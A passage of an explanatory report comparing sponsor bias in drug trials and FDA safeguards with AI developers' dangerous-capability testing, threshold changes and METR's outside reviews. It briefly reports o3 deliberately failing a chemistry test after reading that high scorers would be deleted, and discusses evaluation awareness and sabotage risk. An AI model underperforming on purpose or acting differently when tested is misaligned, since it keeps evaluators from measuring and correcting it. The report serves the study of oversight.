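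Differences in design explained little of the effect, which was still 0.16 after adjustment for dose, length, number of patients, age, sex, severity and drop-outs. This counts against the fidelity explanation, in which manufacturers get better results because they know how to use their own drug, but doesn't rule it out. Oostrom couldn't measure how closely staff monitored patients or how reliably patients took their pills. The best estimate was that measured design features accounted for 4% of the effect, but the interval reached 45%.

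Unpublished trials explained more of the sponsorship effect, but how much more depends on how many exist. Oostrom had results from 77, and adding them reduced the effect by 20%. There are probably many others, since Oostrom's data included results for only 23% of 163 suitable antidepressant trials on a public register. If each of the 77 represents four unpublished trials, the reduction is about 50%. If companies and other funders ran four trials for every one in the whole data set, the reduction is about 90%.

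The 90% figure is uncertain because Oostrom had to count each unpublished trial 19 times to reach it, assuming that the missing trials resemble the 77. Some registered trials may also have stopped early without producing useful results. The 20% estimate is more reliable because it uses only results that someone has seen, but it is probably too low. The sponsorship effect also shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require registration in advance, as we would expect if unpublished trials were a large part of the cause. Fidelity can't explain the part of the effect that comes from unpublished trials, whatever its exact size.

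### The case for sponsors

Manufacturers can fairly say that much of the evidence wouldn't exist without their funding. Oostrom cites estimates that industry pays for 70% of trials and that a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average. A biased trial may still be better than no trial, provided readers know the likely direction of the bias.

Manufacturers can also say that they win more often because they test better drugs. A company that has screened thousands of compounds should fund the most promising ones, so a high success rate would reflect good judgement. Oostrom found that companies fund trials of more effective drugs than governments and academics do. This could explain some of the gap in the Cochrane review, which didn't restrict its comparison to similar trials. But companies also chose weaker drugs for comparison, and neither choice can explain why the same drug does better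 against the same rival when its manufacturer is involved.

The claim that industry trials are larger and better run is partly true. In the 2015 analysis, company-funded trials averaged about 1,300 participants, compared with about 375 in the others, and companies registered their trials more often. But a larger sample reduces only random error, not the bias from a badly chosen comparator or outcome.

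Researchers without a company sponsor also depart from their plans. One example is STAR\*D, a large, very influential, publicly funded study of what to do when a first antidepressant fails. In *Restoring STAR\*D*, Xu, Kim and colleagues (2025) note that the trial's main publications departed from the planned analysis and that earlier reanalyses found lower remission rates than originally reported. Replacing company money with public money would therefore remove one source of bias, but researchers would still need to be held to their protocols.

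The sponsorship effect matters less to patients if doctors and regulators already allow for it. Oostrom estimated that properly discounting sponsored results would reduce approvals of psychiatric drugs by about 10% and prescriptions by 8% to 18%. Those figures assume that nobody discounts sponsored results now, but there is some evidence that doctors trust a trial less when they know a drug company paid for it.

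## How drug regulation limits the sponsor's freedom

Drug regulators leave most testing to the company that wants to sell the drug. But a company can't sell a new drug in the United States without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the agency can set conditions for how the company tests it. Other laws and medical journals add further rules. Rules tend to work best when a company must follow them to get something it wants.

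### Registration before the trial starts

To register a trial, researchers enter its purpose, design and main outcome in a public database, so outsiders can notice if its results never appear or if the published article reports a different outcome. The US register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but registrations lagged at first. In 2004 leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and the registration rate rose by 73% over five months in 2005. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) recount this history in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* and add that many of the journals still publish trials registered late or not at all.

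*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examines whether registering trials affected their results. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government body. None of the 30 trials that reported before 2000 had been registered before publication, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 that reported from 2000 onwards had been registered before publication, and 2 of them (8%) found such a benefit.

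Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If their researchers had been free to present that benefit as the main result, about half of the later trials might have counted as positive, close to the earlier share.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The later trials didn't use tougher comparisons, since 64% of them used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Companies were still involved, since 23 of the 25 later trials had some company funding or free drugs. But routine heart care had improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help, and the institute had become more closely involved in running the trials.

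The choice of outcomes also changed. By a rough sorting of the trials Kaplan and Irvin list, about half of the earlier ones measured a surrogate such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. This can't explain the whole decline in trials finding a benefit, because the share also fell among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and other clinical events, from 7 of 14 earlier trials to 1 of 21 later ones.

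The dates are a more serious problem for the registration explanation. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before the register opened, and two reported their results in the year it opened. Most of these researchers therefore registered partway through, when they had probably already settled on a main outcome. Very large trials also often find no benefit. Only 33 of the 120 in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* significantly favoured the treatment. Registration may well have contributed to the decline, but the fall from 57% to 8% is a poor estimate of its effect, and Kaplan and Irvin said their design couldn't establish a cause.

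### Fixing the main outcome with the regulator

The FDA receives a trial's protocol before the trial begins and judges the trial by the main outcome named there, so a company gains nothing with the agency by later switching to an outcome with more favorable results. A trial register also records the main outcome, but a journal may not check an article against it.

The company can still present the trial differently to doctors. The antidepressant desvenlafaxine failed to beat a placebo on the main outcome in two trials, 309 and 317. The only article about them pooled the two and used a different statistical method for patients who dropped out, which made the pooled result significant. Readers had to reach the fifth page of the results section to learn that neither trial had succeeded on its own. When Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's figures for the planned analysis, the benefit was 0.10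 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.27).

Agreeing on an outcome for each trial doesn't limit how many trials a company runs. Vilazodone, an antidepressant that the FDA approved in 2011, succeeded in two trials and failed in five. Three of the failed trials used lower doses than the successful ones. A placebo with a 2.5% chance of success in each trial would have about a 0.06% chance of succeeding in two out of two, but about a 1.2% chance of succeeding in at least two out of seven. The FDA knew about all seven vilazodone trials and could allow for the failures, but a doctor searching the journals would have found only the two successes.

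### Blinding and monitoring committees

Blinding prevents the people running a trial from rating patients more generously because they know those patients are taking the drug. This matters most for outcomes that depend on judgement, such as a depression score. Blinding also prevents them from choosing an analysis because it favours the drug, which is why it mattered whether the extra outcomes in Study 329 were added before or after unblinding.

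Side effects can undermine blinding, because a patient with a dry mouth may guess that the pill isn't a placebo. But stricter blinding would probably remove little of the sponsorship effect, since manufacturers' trials in the Cochrane review were already better blinded than other trials.

When the people running a trial don't know who is taking the drug, they can't easily see that it is hurting participants. Many large trials therefore have an independent data monitoring committee, which compares the groups while the trial continues and can recommend stopping it. In early 2026, one such committee reviewed six months of safety data on buntanetap, an experimental drug for Alzheimer's disease, and recommended that the trial continue unchanged (Psychiatric Times, 2026). This is reassuring about the drug's safety so far, but it doesn't show that the drug works.

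Checking a trial's results repeatedly raises the chance of a false positive. If researchers checked a useless drug's results five times and stopped as soon as the p-value fell below 0.05, they would find a "significant" difference about 14% of the time instead of 5%. To prevent this, before the trial begins, committees set stricter thresholds for early checks.

Stopping a trial early also means learning less from it. PREVENT, one of the two later heart-institute trials that found a benefit, ended early because the treatment was preventing blood clots. Kaplan and Irvin note that a full-length trial might also have shown fewer deaths.

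A committee usually advises the sponsor, which makes the final decision and has often chosen the committee's members. Measuring how much difference these committees make is hard because it would require comparable trials without them.

### The regulator's own analysis

A company seeking approval for a drug has to give the FDA the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials of that drug. The agency also gets data on individual patients, so its statisticians can rerun the planned analysis and try others instead of relying on the company's summary. Access to these results and data is the main reason researchers trust FDA reviews more than journal articles.

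FDA inspectors also visit trial sites and compare patients' records with what the company submitted. They can catch invented data or missing consent forms. RAPS's *FDA cites companies for CGMP violations, informed consent failure* describes a recent warning to a company that hadn't told participants enough about the trial. But inspectors can't visit every site, and an inspection won't reveal that the company chose a weak comparator.

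Reanalysis can't supply data that the company never collected. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases. FDA experts argued against approving it, partly because the manufacturer had provided "limited safety data". The agency approved it anyway in 2021, on condition that the manufacturer run a safety study of 300 patients.

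By autumn 2025 the study had enrolled 21 patients. Even if none of them had suffered liver damage, the true rate could have been as high as about 13%. If none of 300 patients had suffered it, that upper limit would have been 1%. The FDA has since identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug possibly or probably caused, and in April 2026 it proposed withdrawing approval.

Tavneos may not be typical. RAPS's *Study* reports that companies completed the required studies for nearly nine in ten drugs that had such conditions, and published most of the results. Hilzenrath found many studies behind schedule, but a late study can still be finished. A company has less reason to hurry once it is selling the drug.

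### Publishing the results

To test whether journals had become more reliable, Turner and colleagues' 2022 study compared journal articles with FDA reviews for 30 trials of four antidepressants that the agency approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%). For the 12 older drugs in the team's 2008 study, journals had accurately reported only 4 of 37 negative trials (11%), by the newer study's count.

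Journal articles also exaggerated the average benefit of the newer drugs less, by 0.05 standard deviations compared with 0.10 for the older ones. The exaggeration disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, but this test is lenient because the approved doses are the ones that did well.

Their list of trials also suggests that registration helped. The table covers the 15 negative trials.

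| Negative trials | Reported accurately | Presented as positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a registry number | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Without a registry number | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Every registered trial reached a journal, though two did so only in the misleading desvenlafaxine article. Registration should have this effect, since it makes a trial hard to hide but doesn't ensure an honest account of it. The evidence is still weak, because five of the six unpublished trials were of vilazodone, and decisions about that one drug could explain most of the pattern. Turner and colleagues add that lawsuits and bad publicity might have improved reporting of antidepressant trials even without new rules.

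The law also requires many sponsors to post results on the register, normally within a year of finishing the trial. In an internal analysis, the FDA (2026) found no posted results for 29.6% of the trials that were very likely to fall under the requirement. In March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Early-stage trials are exempt, so they can legally remain hidden.

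Some of the missing results are probably oversights. *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes two lawyers who said that researchers may not know about the requirement or may forget the deadline. But sponsors also risk little by not reporting. The FDA can fine them up to $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small compared with the value of a successful drug, and it had imposed no fines in the previous five years.

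Formal warnings seem to work, although the FDA has rarely sent them. The advocacy group UAEM found that they had mostly led to compliance when the agency had issued only five. The agency sent two more in October 2026, to Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Sending many more would be an easy way to find out whether warnings still work when they are routine.

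The European Union has a similar problem. In *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, Bruckner examined the first 234 trials due to report under rules that took effect in 2022. Sponsors posted results on time for 116 trials and late for 20, and posted nothing substantive for the other 98. Bruckner's team also found 47 documents posted as results that left out the number of participants or data on a main outcome, which suggests that nobody had checked them. The European Medicines Regulatory Network has promised that its quarterly reports will include the number of trials with results by the end of 2026.

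### The regulator's own conflict of interest

The FDA has interests too. Since 1992 drug companies have paid it fees, and in return it has agreed to decide on most applications by a deadline. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent on reviewing new drugs in 2008. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) recounts critics' charge that the fees made the FDA too dependent on the companies it regulates. A company pays whether or not its drug wins approval, so the agency doesn't earn more by approving a particular drug. A more specific worry is that the deadlines could lead reviewers to approve a drug before resolving their doubts.

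In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA said it couldn't reproduce their numbers. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five serious warnings, but said that the FDA's records were also missing many. In the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved shortly before a deadline later received the FDA's strongest warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5% of the 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

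These percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few errors could change the result considerably. The two sides also seem to have disagreed about which drugs belonged in which group. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* cites an FDA official who said that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline, but only 28% did in Carpenter's data.

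Carpenter and three colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more data and showed that approvals bunched up before deadlines. Priority drugs, which have a six-month deadline, were approved at eight times the rate in the sixth month as in the fourth, and there was no such peak before the deadlines existed. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later serious warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Both estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for withdrawals runs from about 1.5 to 32.

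Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis did not account for obvious differences between the drugs. After they corrected for both, the link was no longer statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so this reply also came from an interested party.

The evidence that approvals bunch before deadlines is convincing, but it is uncertain whether rushing causes harm. Reviewers might leave the hardest decisions until the deadline, in which case those drugs would have more problems even if nobody had rushed. Deadlines also have benefits, since patients gain when an effective drug arrives sooner. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Carpenter and colleagues proposed relying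 more on extra staff and less on deadlines, Psychiatric Times reported. Fees could pay for that staff, so someone could oppose the deadlines and still support the fees.

### What society accepts for drugs

Society accepts these safeguards even though they are slow and expensive. Oostrom cites an estimate that a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average. In the European Union, sponsors wait a median of 118 days for a decision on their application to start a trial, according to RAPS's *Report EU makes progress toward 2030 clinical trial goals*. The later heart-institute trials took a median of eight years from first funding to the main article, but trials that wait for heart attacks and deaths are unusually long. Study 329 treated each teenager for only eight weeks. After the trials, the FDA aims to decide on a new drug within ten months, or six for a priority drug.

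### What transfers to AI

AI developers could adopt some of these rules quickly. A developer could register each dangerous-capability evaluation before running it, state which score would cross its threshold, and give the full results to outsiders for reanalysis. The registered plan would also have to specify how much effort goes into eliciting the model's capabilities, since a developer could otherwise run the agreed test with too little effort to show what the model can do.

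The timetable for drug regulation doesn't suit AI systems. A drug stays the same after approval, so the results of an eight-year trial still apply to the pills on sale. An AI company can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or change its safeguards at any time, and Anthropic released a successor to Claude Mythos 5.1 within months. A company could easily replace a model before a ten-month review ended.

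Harm is also harder to measure for AI than for drugs. A drug trial can count liver injuries among 300 patients and stop if there are too many. Evaluators can't give 300 people a model and count how many build a weapon, so they measure whether the model has the relevant abilities. These measurements are surrogate outcomes, and a monitoring committee for AI would have to watch test scores and minor incidents instead of injuries.

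The largest difference between drugs and AI is the power to refuse a licence, which is much less established for AI. The FDA sees every mid- and late-stage trial of a new drug because the company can't sell the drug otherwise, yet sponsors fail to post nearly a third of the results they are required to post on the public register. A register of AI tests would probably have similar gaps if it relied only on small fines or goodwill. The enforcer wouldn't have to be a regulator, since journals increased trial registration by refusing to publish unregistered trials. But it would need to control something that AI developers want as much as researchers want publication.

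## How AI developers test their own models for dangerous capabilities

AI developers mostly set the terms of their own tests, whereas the FDA reads a drug trial's protocol before the trial begins. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a voluntary framework that the company has rewritten four times since February 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that all three companies tie decisions about release and safeguards to thresholds, and that their tests help determine whether a model has reached them.

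Anthropic publishes its results in system cards, which accompany new models, and in Risk Reports, which appear every three to six months and cover all the models the public can use, along with some that only staff can use. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model could not replace a world-leading weapons specialist. To reach a conclusion like that, a developer makes many choices, nearly all without needing anyone else's agreement.

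### Describing the harm and setting the threshold

Testers begin with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm and how an AI model could help them. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, but without the rare specialist it would need to design and use a new weapon.

The developer decides which threats its policy covers and sets thresholds only for those. Anthropic's policy covers known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems themselves, and the automation of research. It doesn't cover cyberattacks, although Anthropic tests hacking ability separately. In a commentary titled *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz called the omission odd but accepted that there is a case for it, since cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own.

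Assumptions in a threat model can also make an AI model look safe. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, criticise assessments that assume making a weapon requires tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that people can't easily learn from written instructions. Under that assumption, even good written advice from a model poses little danger. Brent and McKelvey's counterexample is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. Growing a virus takes different skills, so the case doesn't show that the assumption is wrong for biology, but it is a good reason to test it.

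Next, the developer sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it has said it will apply stronger safeguards or make a new decision. Anthropic has two for weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known weapons. The upper one concerns novel weapons. Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, had probably crossed the lower threshold, according to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's findings. *AI and biological risk* describes similar thresholds at OpenAI, one for helping novices and another for helping experts create new threats.

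A developer that sets a high threshold can truthfully report that a model is below it, even if the model is far more dangerous than its predecessor. Anthropic's two weapons thresholds are far apart, so a model could improve a great deal between them without its official classification changing. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes several levels in between, so that outsiders could see how close a model is to the higher threshold.

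### Building the tasks and choosing a baseline

Testers then build tasks that stand in for the harm. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, and uplift trials, which measure how much better people do a task with the model. It also ran automated tests, several for known weapons but only one for novel weapons.

One of the automated tests for Mythos 5.1 was to model and design sequences of RNA, a molecule related to DNA. But the verdict depended mostly on human experts. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the chemical and biological evidence, estimated that there may have been fewer than ten of these experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

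A small panel of experts can miss a dangerous ability. Suppose one expert in four would think of the questions that reveal it. A panel of three would miss it 42% of the time, and a panel of ten 6% of the time. The developer chooses the size of the panel, and a smaller one is cheaper and more likely to find nothing.

The developer also chooses the baseline, the performance against which it compares the model. Suppose 10% of teams could complete a project with the AI models of 2023, 40% with last year's model and 50% with a new one. The new model adds 10 percentage points compared with last year's model, but 40 compared with the models of 2023. A company that always used the previous model as its baseline could report a large increase in danger as several small ones. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold avoids this by using as its baseline what a team could have done with only the best models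 of 2023.

A developer can also compare its model with unusually strong human experts. A model that scores below the world's best virologist may still outperform anyone a terrorist group could recruit.

### Eliciting the model's best performance

Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out a model's full capabilities. They can give it better instructions, tools, more time to reason or several attempts. They also need a version without the usual safeguards, since a model that refuses to answer a question may still be able to answer it.

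Suppose a test has 100 tasks and the developer's threshold is a score of 50%. The model always solves 20 of the tasks, never solves 40, and has a 20% chance of solving each of the other 40 on any one attempt. A better tool would give it the same 20% chance on half of the tasks it never solves.

| Attempts allowed per task | Score without the tool | Score with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 32% |
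| 3 | 40% | 49% |
| 5 | 47% | 60% |
| 10 | 56% | 74% |

The same model scores anywhere from 28% to 74%. A developer that allowed only one attempt per task would find that the tool adds four percentage points and might decide that it hardly matters, but with ten attempts the tool adds 18.

Whether ten attempts are realistic depends on the threat. A hacker can run ten attacks and see which one works. But a weapons team might have to test each of ten designs in a laboratory, so a model that is right one time in ten would be much less useful to the team.

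A model's score can depend heavily on how it is tested. In 2024, Google's Project Naptime gave language models better tools and more room to reason, which raised the score on one group of Meta's hacking tests from 5% to 100%. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its record of policy changes that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low.

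The RNA task raises the same concern about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic told human participants to spend at most two to three hours on it. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens. The tokens would cost $50 at the list price of the related model Fable 5.1. Scientists with the relevant skills earn about $150 to $250 an hour, so their time would cost $300 to $750. Allowing for uncertainty, the reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 evidence estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources.

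Matching the effort of real adversaries matters more here than a fair contest with human participants. Anthropic's threat model assumes a team with millions of dollars, which could run the task a thousand times for $50,000. In 2024 Anthropic replaced a rule that fixed how much computing power to spend on elicitation with a general requirement to match the effort expected of real adversaries. A $50 limit seems hard to reconcile with that requirement. As an easy check, the reviewers suggested publishing how the score changes as the budget grows. If ten million tokens produced about the same score as one million, the limit wouldn't matter.

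Models that recognise a test may also behave differently in it. In an experiment that O'Brien describes, OpenAI's o3 worked out the right answers to a chemistry test but deliberately failed it after reading that high-scoring models would be deleted.

### Arguing from failed tasks

After testing, the developer has to decide what the score means. Most verdicts that a model is below a threshold use rule-out reasoning. The developer argues that anyone able to cause the harm could also do certain tasks, and that because the model failed those tasks, it lacks the dangerous ability. Anthropic used this reasoning for Mythos 5.1, citing the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement.

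How strongly a failed test suggests that a model is harmless depends on how often a dangerous model would fail the same tasks. Suppose a reader starts out 50% confident that a model is harmless, and a harmless model would fail 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would fail only 10% of the time, a failure raises the reader's confidence to about 90%. If poor elicitation would make the dangerous model fail 60% of the time, confidence rises to only 61%. The tasks must also measure abilities that are necessary for the harm. A model that is bad at inventing weapons might still help a team that already has a good idea.

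Developers can't use a test to rule out an ability once the test is saturated, meaning that models score too high for it to distinguish between them or show that they lack the ability. *Section 2*, another outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model beat the best human performance on every automated test of AI research. On one test, which involved making software run faster, Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold improvement, compared with 252-fold for Opus 4.5 and 190-fold for Opus 4.6, two earlier models. These results don't show whether a model could replace a research team.

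A model that passes such tests isn't necessarily dangerous either, since the tests cover only part of a researcher's job. But its developer then needs other evidence that it can't do the whole job. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed its staff and collected examples of mistakes that its researchers wouldn't make. It concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview couldn't yet replace them. Two months earlier, it had reached a similar verdict on Opus 4.6 but admitted that ruling out its threshold for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate to show this.

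Employees know well what a model can do in their own work, and surveying them may reveal weaknesses that a short test would miss. But they may own shares in the company, which gives them a financial interest in the result, and the wording of the question can affect their answers. "Could this model replace you?" will probably get fewer positive answers than "Could this model do most of what a new colleague did last year?" A survey will also mislead if employees misjudge how much the model helps them.

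A better replacement is a harder test with a stated threshold. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report includes one called CoBench, which tests whether models can find the causes of problems that the company's staff had already solved. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score 85%. Model 2, the company's most capable internal model at the time, scored 62.8%, and Mythos Preview scored 54.8%.

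CoBench gives readers a number to check, but Anthropic also chose the problems, and it removed those that Mythos Preview could reliably solve. Suppose it began with 100 problems and removed 40. If Model 2 could also solve those 40, its score on the full set would be about 78%, and the equivalent threshold would be 91%. The distance to the threshold would shrink from 22 points to 13. Removing easy problems is sensible because it keeps a test from saturating, but readers need to know how many were removed to judge how close a model is to the threshold.

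A developer that can no longer rule out an ability can also assume that the model has it. Anthropic did this in 2025, when it applied stronger protections against weapons misuse to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had concluded that "clearly ruling out" the risk was no longer possible, but hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined whether the published tests supported even that decision. Overestimating a model's dangerous abilities is usually a less serious mistake than underestimating them, since unnecessary safeguards cost money and block some legitimate research, while missing ones could contribute to a catastrophe.

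### Moving the threshold

A developer can also change its thresholds. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists changes to two. The February wording below comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as rewritten that month.

| | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Novel weapons: ability | The model can "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | The model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team needn't recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
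| Novel weapons: scale of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Automated AI research | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Models could replace all the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, probably because of automation |

Anthropic changed the weapons threshold on 26 May, saying the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the company described the change as a clarification in the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, published two days later.

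The change looks larger than that, because an assistant can help an expert a great deal without being able to replace one. Under the February wording, the test was significant help. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August, Anthropic wrote that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but don't meet the new threshold.

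The models would not necessarily have crossed the old threshold, which required weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The new version is stricter in that it covers less destructive weapons. It is also more precise about who the team is and what help it already has. Mowshowitz accepted a model substituting for experts as a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only that one. A model might instead let a team work faster or try more designs.

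Anthropic revised the research threshold twice. Readers had pointed out that doubling the rate of progress could mean doubling either the improvement in AI systems or the productivity of researchers. The April version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* specified the improvement in AI systems and added the possibility of replacing all research staff. In July, Anthropic added that meeting the threshold requires progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate it had seen before AI contributed much to the research.

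Suppose progress without much help from AI had never exceeded 10 points a year for long. It would now slow to 5 points without AI tools, but the tools keep it at 10. AI has doubled the rate of progress, which might meet the April threshold. The July version would require progress to reach 20 points a year.

Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress gives little reason to expect. This argument is reasonable, and the new condition relies on past progress, which can be measured, whereas nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without AI tools. But the change raises the threshold, and in the example AI systems would account for half of all progress without crossing it. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in August that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

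Mowshowitz found the new research threshold harder to understand but acceptable, and objected more to the practice of revising thresholds. Their original purpose was to agree in advance what a developer would do if a model had a given capability. Mowshowitz now expects companies to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. They would probably also act cautiously if a model were plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold. Mowshowitz accepts that some revisions are necessary, since rules that nobody can relax would have to be weak from the start, but argues that the standard for changing them should be much higher, especially when a release is approaching.

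Anthropic has long preferred flexibility. In 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests may miss new risks or raise false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Those are good reasons not to fix a test years ahead, but a company could still register each evaluation shortly before running it. It could also judge each new model by both the old and the new wording for a year after any change, so readers could see whether the revision changed a verdict.

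### Writing the report and deciding on release

Anthropic's specialists draft each Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust see the report afterwards. The company needs their approval of the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors' models already pose.

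The company has some internal checks. It must give the full report to at least 200 employees, and it has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. It must also disclose where it has removed material from the public version.

Proposed reporting standards would help outsiders judge the tests that a company does report. In 2025 McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. Developers who follow it explain how each test relates to a real threat, how they built and scored it, how they elicited the model's performance, how well humans did, and how the results affected the conclusion. These details let readers notice problems such as the $50 limit. Small errors in them can matter too. Six days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected the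 description of one test from a limit of one million tokens to no limit.

The reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 evidence agreed that the model probably fell short of the novel-weapons threshold. Their main complaints were that the evidence relied on a small number of experts, that it included no new automated tests since May, and that Anthropic disclosed no outside check of the biology and chemistry evidence. Anthropic had given outsiders a similar version of the model to examine for other risks. A reporting standard would make the first two problems easier to see but wouldn't fix them, because a developer can describe a weak test accurately without improving it.

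Crossing a threshold doesn't automatically stop a release. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, the policy has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. That may be true, but it gives a company another chance to judge in its own favour, since it must estimate how dangerous its rivals' models are and how much good it does by continuing to compete.

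A developer has less incentive to distort a finding about its own model when little depends on it. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic introduced protections against novel weapons with Mythos 5 even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold for them. Anthropic's decision about the research threshold has more consequences, because it helps determine whether the company must obtain an outside review. The review is required if Anthropic decides that a model has crossed the threshold and the public Risk Report is heavily redacted.

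Developers can benefit from frightening test results as well as reassuring ones, because frightening results can advertise a powerful model. Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos Preview could do. *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on its system card, rejects that suspicion about the model's hacking ability, because Anthropic had publicly identified numerous bugs and large technology and security firms had agreed to work with it. Exaggeration would soon have backfired. The advertising motive is probably weaker for weapons than for hacking and research, because few customers would pay more for a model's ability to help design a biological virus. A company could also benefit from both kinds of result by presenting a model as extraordinarily capable but just below the threshold that would oblige the company to do more.

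## What outside evaluators found when they checked AI developers

Outside evaluators have usually agreed with AI developers about how much risk a model poses, but have often found the developers' evidence weaker than the developers made it sound. There are few public cases in which a developer and an outsider judged the same model or event, and most involve Anthropic and METR.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

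In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but "not fully negligible". Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The outside evaluator METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published the same day.

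In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, and in May it reviewed Anthropic's argument that the same model couldn't cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the models Anthropic had by mid-July.

| Review | Anthropic's verdict | METR's verdict | What METR could use | Where they differed |
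|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage, Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low risk | Agreed | Unredacted drafts, written answers, one structured staff interview | One fact, and the strength of some arguments |
| March 2026: sabotage, Opus 4.6 | Very low risk | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak | Unredacted report, written answers, weeks of public use | Whether Anthropic's tests would reveal bad behaviour |
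| May 2026: automated research, Opus 4.6 | Very low risk | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate | Details of a staff survey, METR's own tests, months of public use | One fact, and the strength of the evidence |
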